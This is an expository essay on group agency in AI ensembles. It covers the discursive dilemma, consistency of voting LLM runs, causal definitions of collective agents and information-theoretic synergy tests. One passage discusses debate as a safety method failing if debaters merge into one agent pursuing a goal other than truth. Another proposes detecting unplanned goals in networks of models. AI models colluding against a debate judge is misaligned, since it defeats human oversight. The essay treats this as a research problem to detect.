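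*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits a 2002 paper by List and Pettit with the first mathematical treatment of the dilemma. Their impossibility theorem started the field of *judgment aggregation*. That theorem concerned yes-or-no judgments, while Theorem 1 also covers estimates like those in the GDP example.

*Classification aggregation* (2026) restates a further result for the statements p, q and "p and q". If a rule decides each statement separately, always gives consistent results and follows the members when they are unanimous, it must be an *oligarchy*, meaning that the group accepts a statement exactly when every member of some fixed set accepts it. If that set has only one member, that member is a dictator. If it includes everyone in a group of 10,000 agents, any one of them can block any statement.

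### Ways out and their prices

The most familiar solution is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. In the website case, the models vote on p and on "if p then q", and both pass by two votes to one. q follows, so the group judges that undoing the update will fix the page. If the models had voted only on the conclusion, they would have rejected it by two votes to one. The same three models, with the same views, would undo the update under one procedure but not the other.

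A drawback of this method is that someone has to choose the premises. If the models vote on p and q instead, they accept p and reject q, so the group must deny that undoing the update would help if the update were to blame. If they vote on "if p then q" and on q, the group must conclude that the update didn't break the page. The original premises and these two alternatives reproduce the complete views of Models A, B and C respectively, so whoever chooses the premises also chooses which model's views the group adopts.

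Sometimes there is a good reason for the choice of premises. Legal doctrine specifies which findings should determine liability, and GDP depends by definition on productivity and employment. Dietrich and List think that premise-based voting works well when it is clear which variables are basic and which are derived, but they doubt that this is clear in a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

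A group can also decide questions one after another and let earlier decisions bind later ones. Pettit's example is a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes on other spending in September, a majority may want to increase that too. This can happen even though each member's preferred budget is consistent, because those who oppose higher taxes disagree about what to cut. If the earlier votes are binding, the party has to reject the extra spending. Had it voted on other spending before defence, it would have had to reject the defence increase instead. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has a lot of power, and in a long-running group the order may depend only on which questions happened to come up first.

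A procedure like this also has to check each new decision against all the earlier ones, which can take a lot of computing. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) apply a sequential majority procedure by the game theorists Bezalel Peleg and Shmuel Zamir to statements about what must or may be true. They identify the consistency check as the bottleneck and use the special structure of their statements to make it manageable. A swarm that argues in ordinary English can't do the same, because its statements lack that structure.

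A *distance-based* rule treats all questions equally. It picks the consistent set of judgments nearest to the members' votes taken together. One simple measure of distance is the number of individual votes that a set contradicts. In the website case, Model A's set contradicts none of A's votes, two of B's and two of C's, so its total distance is four. The sets of Models B and C also score four. The remaining consistent set, in which the update is not at fault but undoing it helps anyway, scores five. The rule therefore eliminates only the set that no model holds and leaves the other three tied.

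Ties are rarer with more members or more questions, but the distance measure still needs a justification. Someone has to decide whether a mistake about the cause of a fault matters as much as one about the remedy, or how many workers count for as much as a billion euros. The group could avoid measuring distance by adopting whichever complete set of answers most members submit. But with thirty connected questions, perhaps no two members will submit the same set.

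Letting one member decide is simpler. The group is then as consistent as that member, but it ignores what the others know. Dietrich and List also mention that the median can be consistent by luck. This happens if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. A single member is then in the middle on all of them, and the median returns that member's estimates, which are consistent. A panel whose models differ only in general optimism might satisfy this condition. The experts in the GDP example don't, because Expert 2 has the highest forecast for employment and the lowest for productivity.

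### From repair to autonomy

List and Pettit use the dilemma to argue that some groups are agents. In Pettit's version, a group with a purpose has to make a series of judgments about how to pursue it. Sooner or later, its past judgments will imply an answer to a new question, and a majority of members will reject that answer. A group that tolerates the contradiction can't pursue its purpose effectively, and people will stop taking it seriously. So it has to *collectivise reason*, which means requiring the group's judgments to be consistent, and not only each member's. Pettit calls groups that do this "integrates" and contrasts them with mere aggregates. Because an integrate's judgments can depart from its members' judgments, he considers it an agent in its own right.

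In his most striking example, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose giving up the rise. But each condition still has two votes out of three, so if the group votes on the conditions and derives its decision from the results, it gives up the rise. When the chair announces the result, the group intends something that none of its members intended beforehand.

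Part of the inference is a matter of logic and needs no theory of group minds. If a group always reaches consistent judgments on a non-simple problem and satisfies the other conditions in the table, then by Theorem 1 it must violate issuewise independence. An observer who knows only how the members voted on the pay rise therefore can't work out the group's judgment on it. In that sense, the group's judgments are autonomous.

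But a group can have this kind of autonomy without being an agent. A short program could take the employees' three votes, derive the conclusion, print it and stop. Its conclusion would contradict every member on the pay rise, but nobody would call the employees and the program an agent for that reason. Pettit wouldn't either, since he also requires a shared purpose and constancy over time. He also accepts that the members' judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure fix all of the group's judgments, so the group isn't independent of its members. The dilemma establishes only that nobody can work out the group's judgment on each question from the members' judgments on that question alone.

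The argument also has the opposite problem. Nine runs of a model that repair a website might agree so closely that their majority votes never conflict. The group would then look as coherent as one that had repaired a dozen contradictions, though its judgments would match the majority's on every question. It would be odd if the group could become an agent only once its members started to disagree. The best reply on Pettit's behalf is that the test is what the group would do if a conflict arose. An agent would resolve the conflict, while a group that had merely been lucky would carry on with contradictory judgments. On this reading, agency depends on the ability to repair contradictions, and autonomy is a side effect of that ability.

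Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group acquires that ability. Pettit thinks that people become a group agent when they undertake to reason together, but Townsend finds it hard to see how the group can take this step unless it is already an agent. The puzzle is less pressing for AI systems, because a developer can install the procedure. But one could then object that the reasoning is really the developer's. Pettit considers a similar worry about systems under remote control, and dismisses it for human groups because they form their judgments internally. A checking program that runs as part of an ensemble also seems internal, but an engineer who deletes contradictions from the output every evening does not, unless she counts as a member.

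### Ensembles with and without repair

An ensemble that votes separately on each question has no step that could detect a contradiction between its answers. Researchers have tested the effect of this, mostly with several runs of one model. The clearest test is *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which models turned written descriptions into three kinds of diagram. A valid flowchart, for instance, needs a single starting point from which a reader can reach every other step, and each decision needs at least two labelled exits. Chen and colleagues generated ten versions of each diagram and combined them either by majority vote on each connection or by using a solver to find the valid diagram with the most support among the ten. TheVSecond method is closely related to the distance-based rule. The table gives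 the percentage of diagrams that met all the constraints and, for programs, the percentage that ran without an error.

| | Single output | Majority vote on each connection | Best-supported valid diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowcharts, GPT-4o** | 96.6 | 71.5 | 99.1 |
| **Flowcharts, Llama 3.1-8B** | 94.5 | 51.2 | 98.5 |
| **Taxonomies, GPT-4o** | 83.0 | 75.0 | 99.0 |
| **Taxonomies, Llama 3.1-8B** | 65.0 | 65.0 | 100 |
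| **Programs, GPT-4o** | 71.3 | 77.3 | 100 |
| **Programs, Llama 3.1-8B** | 48.3 | 86.3 | 100 |

The flowcharts come close to a naturally occurring discursive dilemma. Individual outputs were nearly always valid, but with the smaller Llama model, almost half of the flowcharts produced by majority voting were not. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues generated the single outputs with much less randomness than the ten versions used in the vote, so those ten may have contained more errors. By contrast, when the outputs were programs that answer questions about a picture, majority voting produced more programs that ran but fewer correct answers, so a group can evidently become more coherent and less accurate at the same time. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 65 to 52 per cent.

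Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested whether language models answer linked questions consistently. They wrote 390 case files on subjects such as schedules and access rules, and asked linked questions in sets of about five. Each question was whether the file implied a statement, contradicted it or left it open. When DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions separately, only 56 per cent of its sets of answers were consistent. Asking it to write out its reasoning raised this to 60 per cent, and taking a majority vote over 20 runs on each question raised it to 63 per cent.

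Salla and colleagues then had the model keep a running record of its answers in logical form. After each answer, a solver checked whether all the recorded answers could be true together. If not, the solver identified the answers that clashed, and the model revised the new answer or, if necessary, an earlier one. This raised the share of consistent sets of answers to 94 per cent. That score is less informative than the accuracy and speed results, because the procedure aims directly at consistency. Accuracy on individual questions was barely lower than the vote's, at 85 per cent against 86, and the procedure took little more than half as long as the vote.

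These results show that voting does little to remove contradictions. They don't show that it causes them, since the single runs were often inconsistent to begin with. The repair took place within one model, not among several members, but Salla and colleagues describe a version for groups, in which the runs propose answers, the solver discards those that clash with the record, and the rest go to a vote. This rule is sequential, so it has the usual drawback that early answers constrain later ones. Newer models probably contradict themselves less than those in either test, but that wouldn't remove the discursive dilemma, which can arise among members who never contradict themselves.

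Another design adds a final editor. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to read several candidate solutions and write the final one. One reason for this design is that a vote fails when only a minority has the right answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent has instructions to review all the other agents' responses and reach a single coherent conclusion. Such an editor has the last word, like a dictator, but its judgments can depend on what the others wrote. If it saw all nine votes in the website table, it could notice that the majorities clash and decide which one to overrule, but it can't be relied on to do so, given how often DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself when it worked alone.

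The nine runs that repair a website have no editor, but they share a log. Suppose the group has recorded in the log that the update caused the fault and that undoing it would fix any fault it caused. A run that doubts the remedy could accept both judgments as settled and vote to undo the update. It could also vote on its own view each time, which would fill the log with contradictions. To find out which happens, a developer can give the runs a log whose entries imply an answer that most of them reject when asked separately, and see how they vote.

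## A test by prediction

A developer can know a group's aggregation rule exactly and still not know whether the members and the rule together make up an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit (2024) sees this as a serious gap and calls for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit co-founded a research group that, according to the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), works on systems that include both humans and AIs.

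Kulveit wants a theory that describes a group and its members with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract is a different kind of thing from an agent. A suitable theory would also have to represent goals and beliefs, and cover real situations such as a group that gains agency at its members' expense. Kulveit compares the subject today to strategy before game theory, when knowledge of conflict and cooperation was scattered across military books, gambling and board games. Until such a theory exists, Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance as a working test for groups.

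A commenter on Kulveit's post offered a toy model in which the members have goals and the group has none. Two agents each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose to flip. Each agent's choice can make sense by itself, for instance if the agent thinks it is playing a guessing game against an opponent who anticipates its moves. But no goal of the pair explains why both flip. Two flips make all four outcomes equally likely, so their value to the pair is the average of the four outcomes' values. At least one outcome must be worth at least the average, and the pair could have chosen it directly.

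*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, May 2026) turns the working test into a definition. Under this definition, a group is an agent to the extent that an observer can predict its joint behaviour by treating that behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. This is a version of the interpretive account that also requires the predictions to hold under *interventions*, deliberate changes to the group or its surroundings.

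### Systems that would have acted differently

The definition builds on earlier work about single agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

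Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares in a row. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way in the remaining cases. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

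0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if they leave the cheese alone and make the ice so treacherous that it usually slides the wrong way.

A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it merely finds useful. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice. So it cares about the ice only because of the cheese.

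This standard can be stricter than List and Pettit's. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition, although the thermostat together with the people who design thermostats is one. The robot that sets bottles upright isn't an agent by this definition either if its program is fixed, because it would keep trying to lift bottles even if someone reversed its grip so that every attempt knocked one over. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer adapts.

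### Causal games and their mechanisms

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the idea to several agents at once using *causal games*, a framework from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). A causal game is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables include decisions, chance events and utilities, which measure how well each agent does.

Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on its causes. On A and B's message board, whether A posts on a given occasion is a variable, and A's policy about posting is its mechanism. The scores are variables too, and the scoring rule is their mechanism. A moderator who deletes one of A's posts without warning changes a variable, and neither agent can adjust its policy beforehand. A moderator who announces a new scoring rule changes a mechanism, and both agents may respond with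 new policies.

A's best policy can depend on B's policy and vice versa, so the diagram of mechanisms may contain loops. A *solution* is a set of mechanisms that are all consistent with one another. When every agent has one policy to choose and plays a best response, the solutions are the Nash equilibria.

Jørgensen and colleagues then define an agent relative to two things. One is a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. The other is a notion of rationality R, which specifies the policies an agent with that utility function might adopt in each situation, where a situation c is a setting of all the other mechanisms. Under best response, R allows a policy s only if it maximises

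E(U | s, c)

which is the expected utility of adopting s in situation c. A mechanism is an agent, relative to R and U, if the policy it adopts is among the allowed ones in every possible situation, including situations that never arise.

If U gives every outcome the same number, every policy is a best response, so anything counts as an agent under this test, including the rock. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that behaves differently in at least two situations even when it receives the same inputs, which includes the firm but excludes the rock.

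Kenton and colleagues' test only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, but few real agents choose well in every situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is. The measure is based on how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. In a simpler maze without ice, a mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that wanders at random scores 0. The measure applies to single systems, and Jørgensen and colleagues needed something similar for groups.

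### Replacing many agents with one

They used *causal abstraction*, which other researchers had developed for models without agents. A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that correctly predicts the behavior of a more detailed one, including under interventions. For a group, the detailed model gives each member its own decisions and policy, and the simple model replaces the members with a single decision-maker.

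Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. For the nine runs that repair a website, it might convert nine proposed commands into the most popular one. The other, ω, converts interventions. If the developer gives all nine runs the information that they can no longer restart the server, ω might turn this into a single repairer who knows that it can't restart the server. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

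P_{M, y}(τ(V)) = P_{M\*, ω(y)}(V\*)

for every intervention y that ω can translate, and also when nobody intervenes. M is the detailed model and V its variables, M\* and V\* are their counterparts in the simple model, and P gives the probabilities of the outcomes. In words: change something in the detailed model, let the agents settle on new policies, and summarise the outcome. Then translate the change into the simple model, let its one agent settle on a policy, and look at the outcome there. The two results must be the same. In a *strong* abstraction, every change that one could make to the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

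A model can have several solutions, and the equation holds only if all of them match. Under the changed scoring rule, A and B have two equilibria, one in which both post and one in which both withhold. A single agent that wanted a high total score would always post. The detailed model therefore has an outcome that the simple one lacks, so the pair isn't a group agent with that goal, even if the theory fits well while both keep posting.

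The definition meets Kulveit's first demand. The group and its members are both mechanisms in the same kind of model, so one could repeat the step and ask whether several groups make up a larger agent. The definition handles beliefs less well. In the basic version, every agent responds to the other mechanisms as they really are, so a company can't have different beliefs about the world from its employees.

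### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* that uses those predictions to choose an action. Suppose a system can pull one of two levers and receives a reward of 1 when a lamp lights. The left lever lights the lamp 30 per cent of the time and the right lever 60 per cent. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so the actor pulls the right one.

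Neither part maximises the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the lever it pulls, so it would do just as well if the critic's predictions were too high. If someone changed the levers but kept the critic's predictions fixed, the actor would keep pulling the same lever. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward and Y is the prediction for the lever pulled. It does best by predicting accurately, whether the reward is large or small.

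Yet the pair behaves as if it wanted the reward. If the right lever starts to light the lamp only 10 per cent of the time, the critic's prediction for that lever falls to 0.1 and the actor switches to the left. If the reward then starts to come when the lamp stays dark, the predictions become 0.7 for the left lever and 0.9 for the right, and the actor switches back to the right.

Kenton and colleagues had already discussed this system, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had used to question a method for reading an agent's incentives off a causal diagram. Applied to a plausible diagram of an actor and a critic, the method implied that the system wasn't trying to influence the lamp or the reward, which is clearly wrong. Kenton and colleagues showed that the correct diagram has two agents. They also stated, without argument, that a coarser diagram with one reward-maximising agent is accurate.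 Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the argument by proving that the single agent is a strong abstraction of the pair, because it and the pair choose the same action for every setting of the levers and the reward.

The proof covers only interventions that can be translated into the simple model, which has no counterpart to the critic. If someone tampers with the critic so that it overrates the worse lever, the actor will pull that lever, and a prediction based on the pair's supposed desire for reward will fail. An engineer who can alter only the lamp and the reward can therefore safely treat the pair as one agent, but an attacker with access to the critic should not.

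### Ruling a group agent out

For safety, it would be at least as useful to know when a group *can't* become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and two further conditions hold:

1. The policies of the members that make up the supposed group agent are fixed, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
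2. The simple model preserves all the information that the members receive as inputs to their decisions.

If no member changes its policy between any two situations, the members' combined response to any given input stays the same. By the consistency equation, the group's response in the simple model must also stay the same. The group is therefore not a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent would respond differently in at least two situations.

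The second condition excludes cases in which a group only seems to adapt. For example, several trading programs with fixed rules might track the prices of two shares, while the simple model includes only the average price. If falls in the average used to come mostly from one share and now come mostly from the other, the programs will respond differently when the average falls. In the simple model they will seem to have adapted, although their rules have not changed.

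The result is modest, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a first example. Members with fixed policies aren't non-trivial agents themselves, so the result rules out an agent that emerges from parts that don't adapt. It doesn't cover a group whose members are already agents, the case that worries most people.

It is also unclear whether the result covers language models, whose parameters normally stay fixed while they work. If a modeller counts everything in a model's prompt as input, the model's policy is fixed and the first condition holds. On that description, the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem could not have formed a non-trivial agent under the second condition, but none of them was a non-trivial agent individually either. If the modeller instead counts what a model has read about its situation as part of its policy, the members adapt and the result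 no longer applies.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To show how the definition works in practice, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

U_ci = a_ci q_c − b_ci q_c² − d_ci Q²

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The first term is the citizen's benefit from the country's pollution, the second is a cost that rises ever faster, and the third is the harm from pollution everywhere. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions reduce a, as a tax or a campaign might.

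In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens play a game and reach a Nash equilibrium. In the simple model, each country is a single agent whose utility has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. Setting the derivative of that utility to zero gives the country's best response:

q_c = A_c / 2B_c − (D_c / B_c) Q

So a country pollutes less when the world total is higher. Only two ratios matter here, α = A/B and δ = D/B.

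One observation of a country's pollution isn't enough to determine both α and δ, so Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the interventions change only α. They estimated a country's δ by changing citizens' preferences only in the other countries, ten times, and measuring how the country's own pollution responded to the world total. Then they trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to perform the translation ω. Its input was the changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences, and its output was an α for each country. They tested the result on 500 new interventions, against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels without any intervention. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries, for three voting rules.

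| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error of the baseline** | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| **Error with countries as agents** | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| **Change in error** | 95.0% lower | 88.6% lower | 9.3% higher |

For scale, the world total under VCG would be about 8 with no intervention if the citizens' preferences were at the midpoints of the ranges they were drawn from.

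The VCG mechanism picks the pollution level with the highest total value to the country's citizens, and charges payments that give them a reason to report their preferences truthfully. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, with A equal to the sum of the citizens' a's, and likewise for B and D. The country is therefore an agent under the definition, and the consistency equation holds exactly. The remaining error of 0.062 arises because the network learns ω imperfectly.

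Under median voting, each citizen has a favourite level given what other countries do, and the country adopts the middle one. That choice does not maximise any fixed sum of utilities. A tax that affects some citizens more than others can put a different person in the middle, and the country then acts as if its tastes had changed to that person's. But when a country has a hundred or more citizens with broadly similar preferences, those near the middle want almost the same thing, so the country's apparent tastes shift only slightly. This is probably why the approximation works so well.

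The random dictator rule draws one citizen from each country, and that citizen's preferences decide the outcome. In any single draw the country is as coherent as one person, but its goals change from draw to draw, and ω has to return a single α for each country without information about which citizen was drawn. Most of the error comes from this lottery, since the baseline's error is also almost four times as large as under the other rules. A simple model that treated each country's preferences as random might do much better, because it could predict how often each outcome occurs. So the result counts against treating the country as one agent with stable goals, but it isn't evidence that its behaviour has no pattern.

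### How much freedom the observer has

Jørgensen and colleagues concede that any mechanism can be described as an agent if any utility function is allowed. Requiring non-trivial behaviour rules out objects such as rocks, but it still allows contrived goals. An observer could describe a swarm that wastes its time as an agent that wants to waste time, and then adjust the goal whenever the swarm did something unexpected.

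The simulation allows a good deal of this freedom. Rearranging the country's best response gives

α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q)

so for any pollution levels whatsoever, some set of α's makes all five countries look like perfect agents. The network could choose a new α for every intervention, and it could use the preferences of every citizen in the world to do so. Its low errors for median voting establish that the outcome depends on citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn. A second network, trained to predict pollution directly with no mention of countries' goals, might have done just as well, and Jørgensen and colleagues report no such comparison. The agent model would have more to offer on questions such as how country A would react if country B adopted a certain policy. For those questions A's goals stay fixed, and the model has to get the response right. Jørgensen and colleagues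 mention this use but didn't test it.

Research on single neural networks shows that a translation can be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, causal abstraction can match any algorithm to any neural network if the translation is unrestricted. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. One remedy is to allow only linear translations, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether these are too permissive or too restrictive. Jørgensen and colleagues let the restrictions vary by application. That is reasonable for a general definition, but two researchers who choose different restrictions could reach opposite conclusions about the same swarm.

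The verdict also depends on R, the notion of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two agents that have the same goal. Each chooses 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1. But if each agent plays a best response, the pair can also settle on 0 and 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model has two solutions and the simple model has one, so the pair isn't a group agent.

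Now suppose each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover* rationality. Each then chooses 1, and the pair becomes a group agent, although its members and their goal have not changed. This may matter in practice for AI systems, because they may interact with copies of themselves or be able to inspect one another's parameters.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a different answer when agents share a goal. They applied it to a human and a robot with the same utility function, and it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regarded this as an error and hoped to correct it. The two-agent example supports their view, since a common goal doesn't guarantee that agents will coordinate on the best way to achieve it.

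Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that problems like these affect every such measure. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze that contains a black hole instead of cheese. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up in the black hole, so wandering at random works as well as any other strategy for getting there. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They also ask how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat.

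Jørgensen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they set out to measure fit. Interventions can often settle how specific a goal is. The nine runs might be trying to make the checkout page load or to let customers pay. While the page is down, they would issue the same commands under either goal. If the developer then breaks the connection to the payment company while the page loads normally, the runs should stop if they only want the page to load, but keep working if they want customers to be able to pay. Some finer distinctions will always be untested, but a forecaster needs only those that matter in the situations she cares about.

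Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about computation is harder to answer. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Nobody could solve such a game for 10,000 agents. An observer can avoid the calculation by running the real system and recording what it does, but she has to run it again for each intervention.

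The task was also easier with simulated citizens than it would be with real agents, because the citizens always reached an equilibrium, their preferences came from narrow ranges, and the countries' utility had the same form as the citizens' utility. People and language models are less orderly, so a low error in the simulation is weak evidence that real countries or swarms are agents.

### Proposals for language models

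Jørgensen and colleagues ran no experiments with language models, but their appendices suggest how researchers might begin. Instead of requiring an exact best response, the notion of rationality could allow any policy whose expected utility is within a small margin of the best one, or describe the rule by which the agents learn. A harder problem is that the framework describes agents that have settled on their policies, whereas agents that learn at the same time can keep adjusting to one another and never settle. For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each member's whole policy as one move in a smaller game, whose payoffs researchers estimate by running the policies against one another.

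Jørgensen and colleagues propose *debate* as one application. In this safety method, AI systems argue against each other so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the debaters came to act as one agent with some goal other than the truth, a judge could no longer rely on either to correct the other. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like their proposition could help to rule this out. The current proposition applies only to debaters with fixed policies, so a stronger one would be needed for debaters that adapt to each other.

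They also propose looking for unplanned goals in networks of language models that share a memory, a communication channel or just an environment. A researcher would ask whether the network as a whole acts like one agent and, if so, what it seems to be optimising. To limit her own freedom of interpretation, she could write down a few candidate goals and fix the translations before intervening. She could then compare the predictions with those of a model of the separate members, as well as with the assumption that nothing changes.

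The number of repeats required could be a serious obstacle. The pollution simulation used 1,000 interventions for training and 500 for testing, but it takes a few minutes on a laptop. Nobody is likely to pay for 1,500 repeats of an effort as expensive as the one on the Navier–Stokes problem. These tests will therefore probably start with small groups such as the nine runs, where a developer can restore the same broken website repeatedly and change one thing at a time.

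## Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test requires an observer to run the same group many times and change something each time, whereas a statistical test needs only a record of what the members did. Riedl (2025) developed a statistical test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to distinguish mere aggregates from groups with a structure of their own. Under this test, a group has such a structure if its members' combined behaviour predicts what happens next in a way that no single member's behaviour does.

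### Information that only the whole carries

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. Riedl measures the mutual information between what the members do now and what they or the group do later.

*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses a person's two eyes to explain how such information divides. Colour remains visible with either eye closed, so information about colour is *redundant*. Some information about depth is *synergistic* because it comes only from combining the two images. Information that only one eye provides, such as the left eye's view of the far left, is *unique*.

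Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 by flipping a coin. In the next round, a program posts 1 if their choices differed and 0 if they matched, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR).

| A's choice | B's choice | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's choice alone carries zero bits of information about what the program will post, and so does B's. Together the two choices carry one bit, so all of the information is synergistic. If the program copied A's choice, the bit would be unique to A. If A and B always made the same choice and the program copied it, the bit would be redundant.

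In general, the information that A and B together carry about a later outcome Y is the sum of four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = Red + Un_A + Un_B + Syn

A alone carries Red + Un_A, B alone carries Red + Un_B, and the two together carry Red + Un_A + Un_B + Syn, where Syn is the synergy. An observer can measure these three totals, but there are four unknowns, so she needs a further assumption. A common one sets Red equal to the smaller of the amounts that A and B carry alone. In the XOR example both of those amounts are zero, so the one bit that A and B carry together is all synergy.

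Riedl applies this split to every pair of agents in a group, measuring how well their current actions jointly predict their next ones. Looking at pairs keeps the calculation manageable but can miss patterns that involve more than two agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example with three coin flips and an outcome that depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Any two flips carry no information about the outcome, but all three together carry one bit.

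A separate measure, from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, covers the whole group at once. It starts with a quantity V that describes the group, such as its total error, and compares how well V predicts its own next value with how well the members' separate actions X_k do:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

If Ψ is positive, the group quantity carries information about its own future that the members don't carry separately. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for each member that carries it. If ten members all carry the same bit, it subtracts ten bits.

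### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tested these measures on a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents hear only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others there are.

Agents do worse in this game when they behave alike. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 247. If they all guess 24, the total is 240, and if they then all guess 25, it is 250. They can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, seven could guess 25 while the other three stay at 24.

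Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first, plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and choose a guess that complements theirs.

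Synergy appeared with all three prompts, but asking agents to think about one another did not increase it. On the pairwise measure, synergy was statistically significant in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the full prompt. On the whole-group measure, the typical value was above zero for every prompt. But only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed a threshold that about 5 per cent should pass by chance, so that finding depends on pooling the groups.

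The full prompt had a clearer effect on how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing with the plain prompt or with personas alone, but with the full prompt they carried clearly more information than chance would explain. However, three agents' guesses carried little more information than those of the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the group's total rather than coordinating in a more intricate way among three or more of them.

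Division of labour also increased. Riedl checked whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others, or changed their guesses at different rates. More groups showed such differences with personas than with the plain prompt, and even more did with the full prompt. It didn't seem to matter which personas a group had or how varied they were, so perhaps the agents just needed something to make them different.

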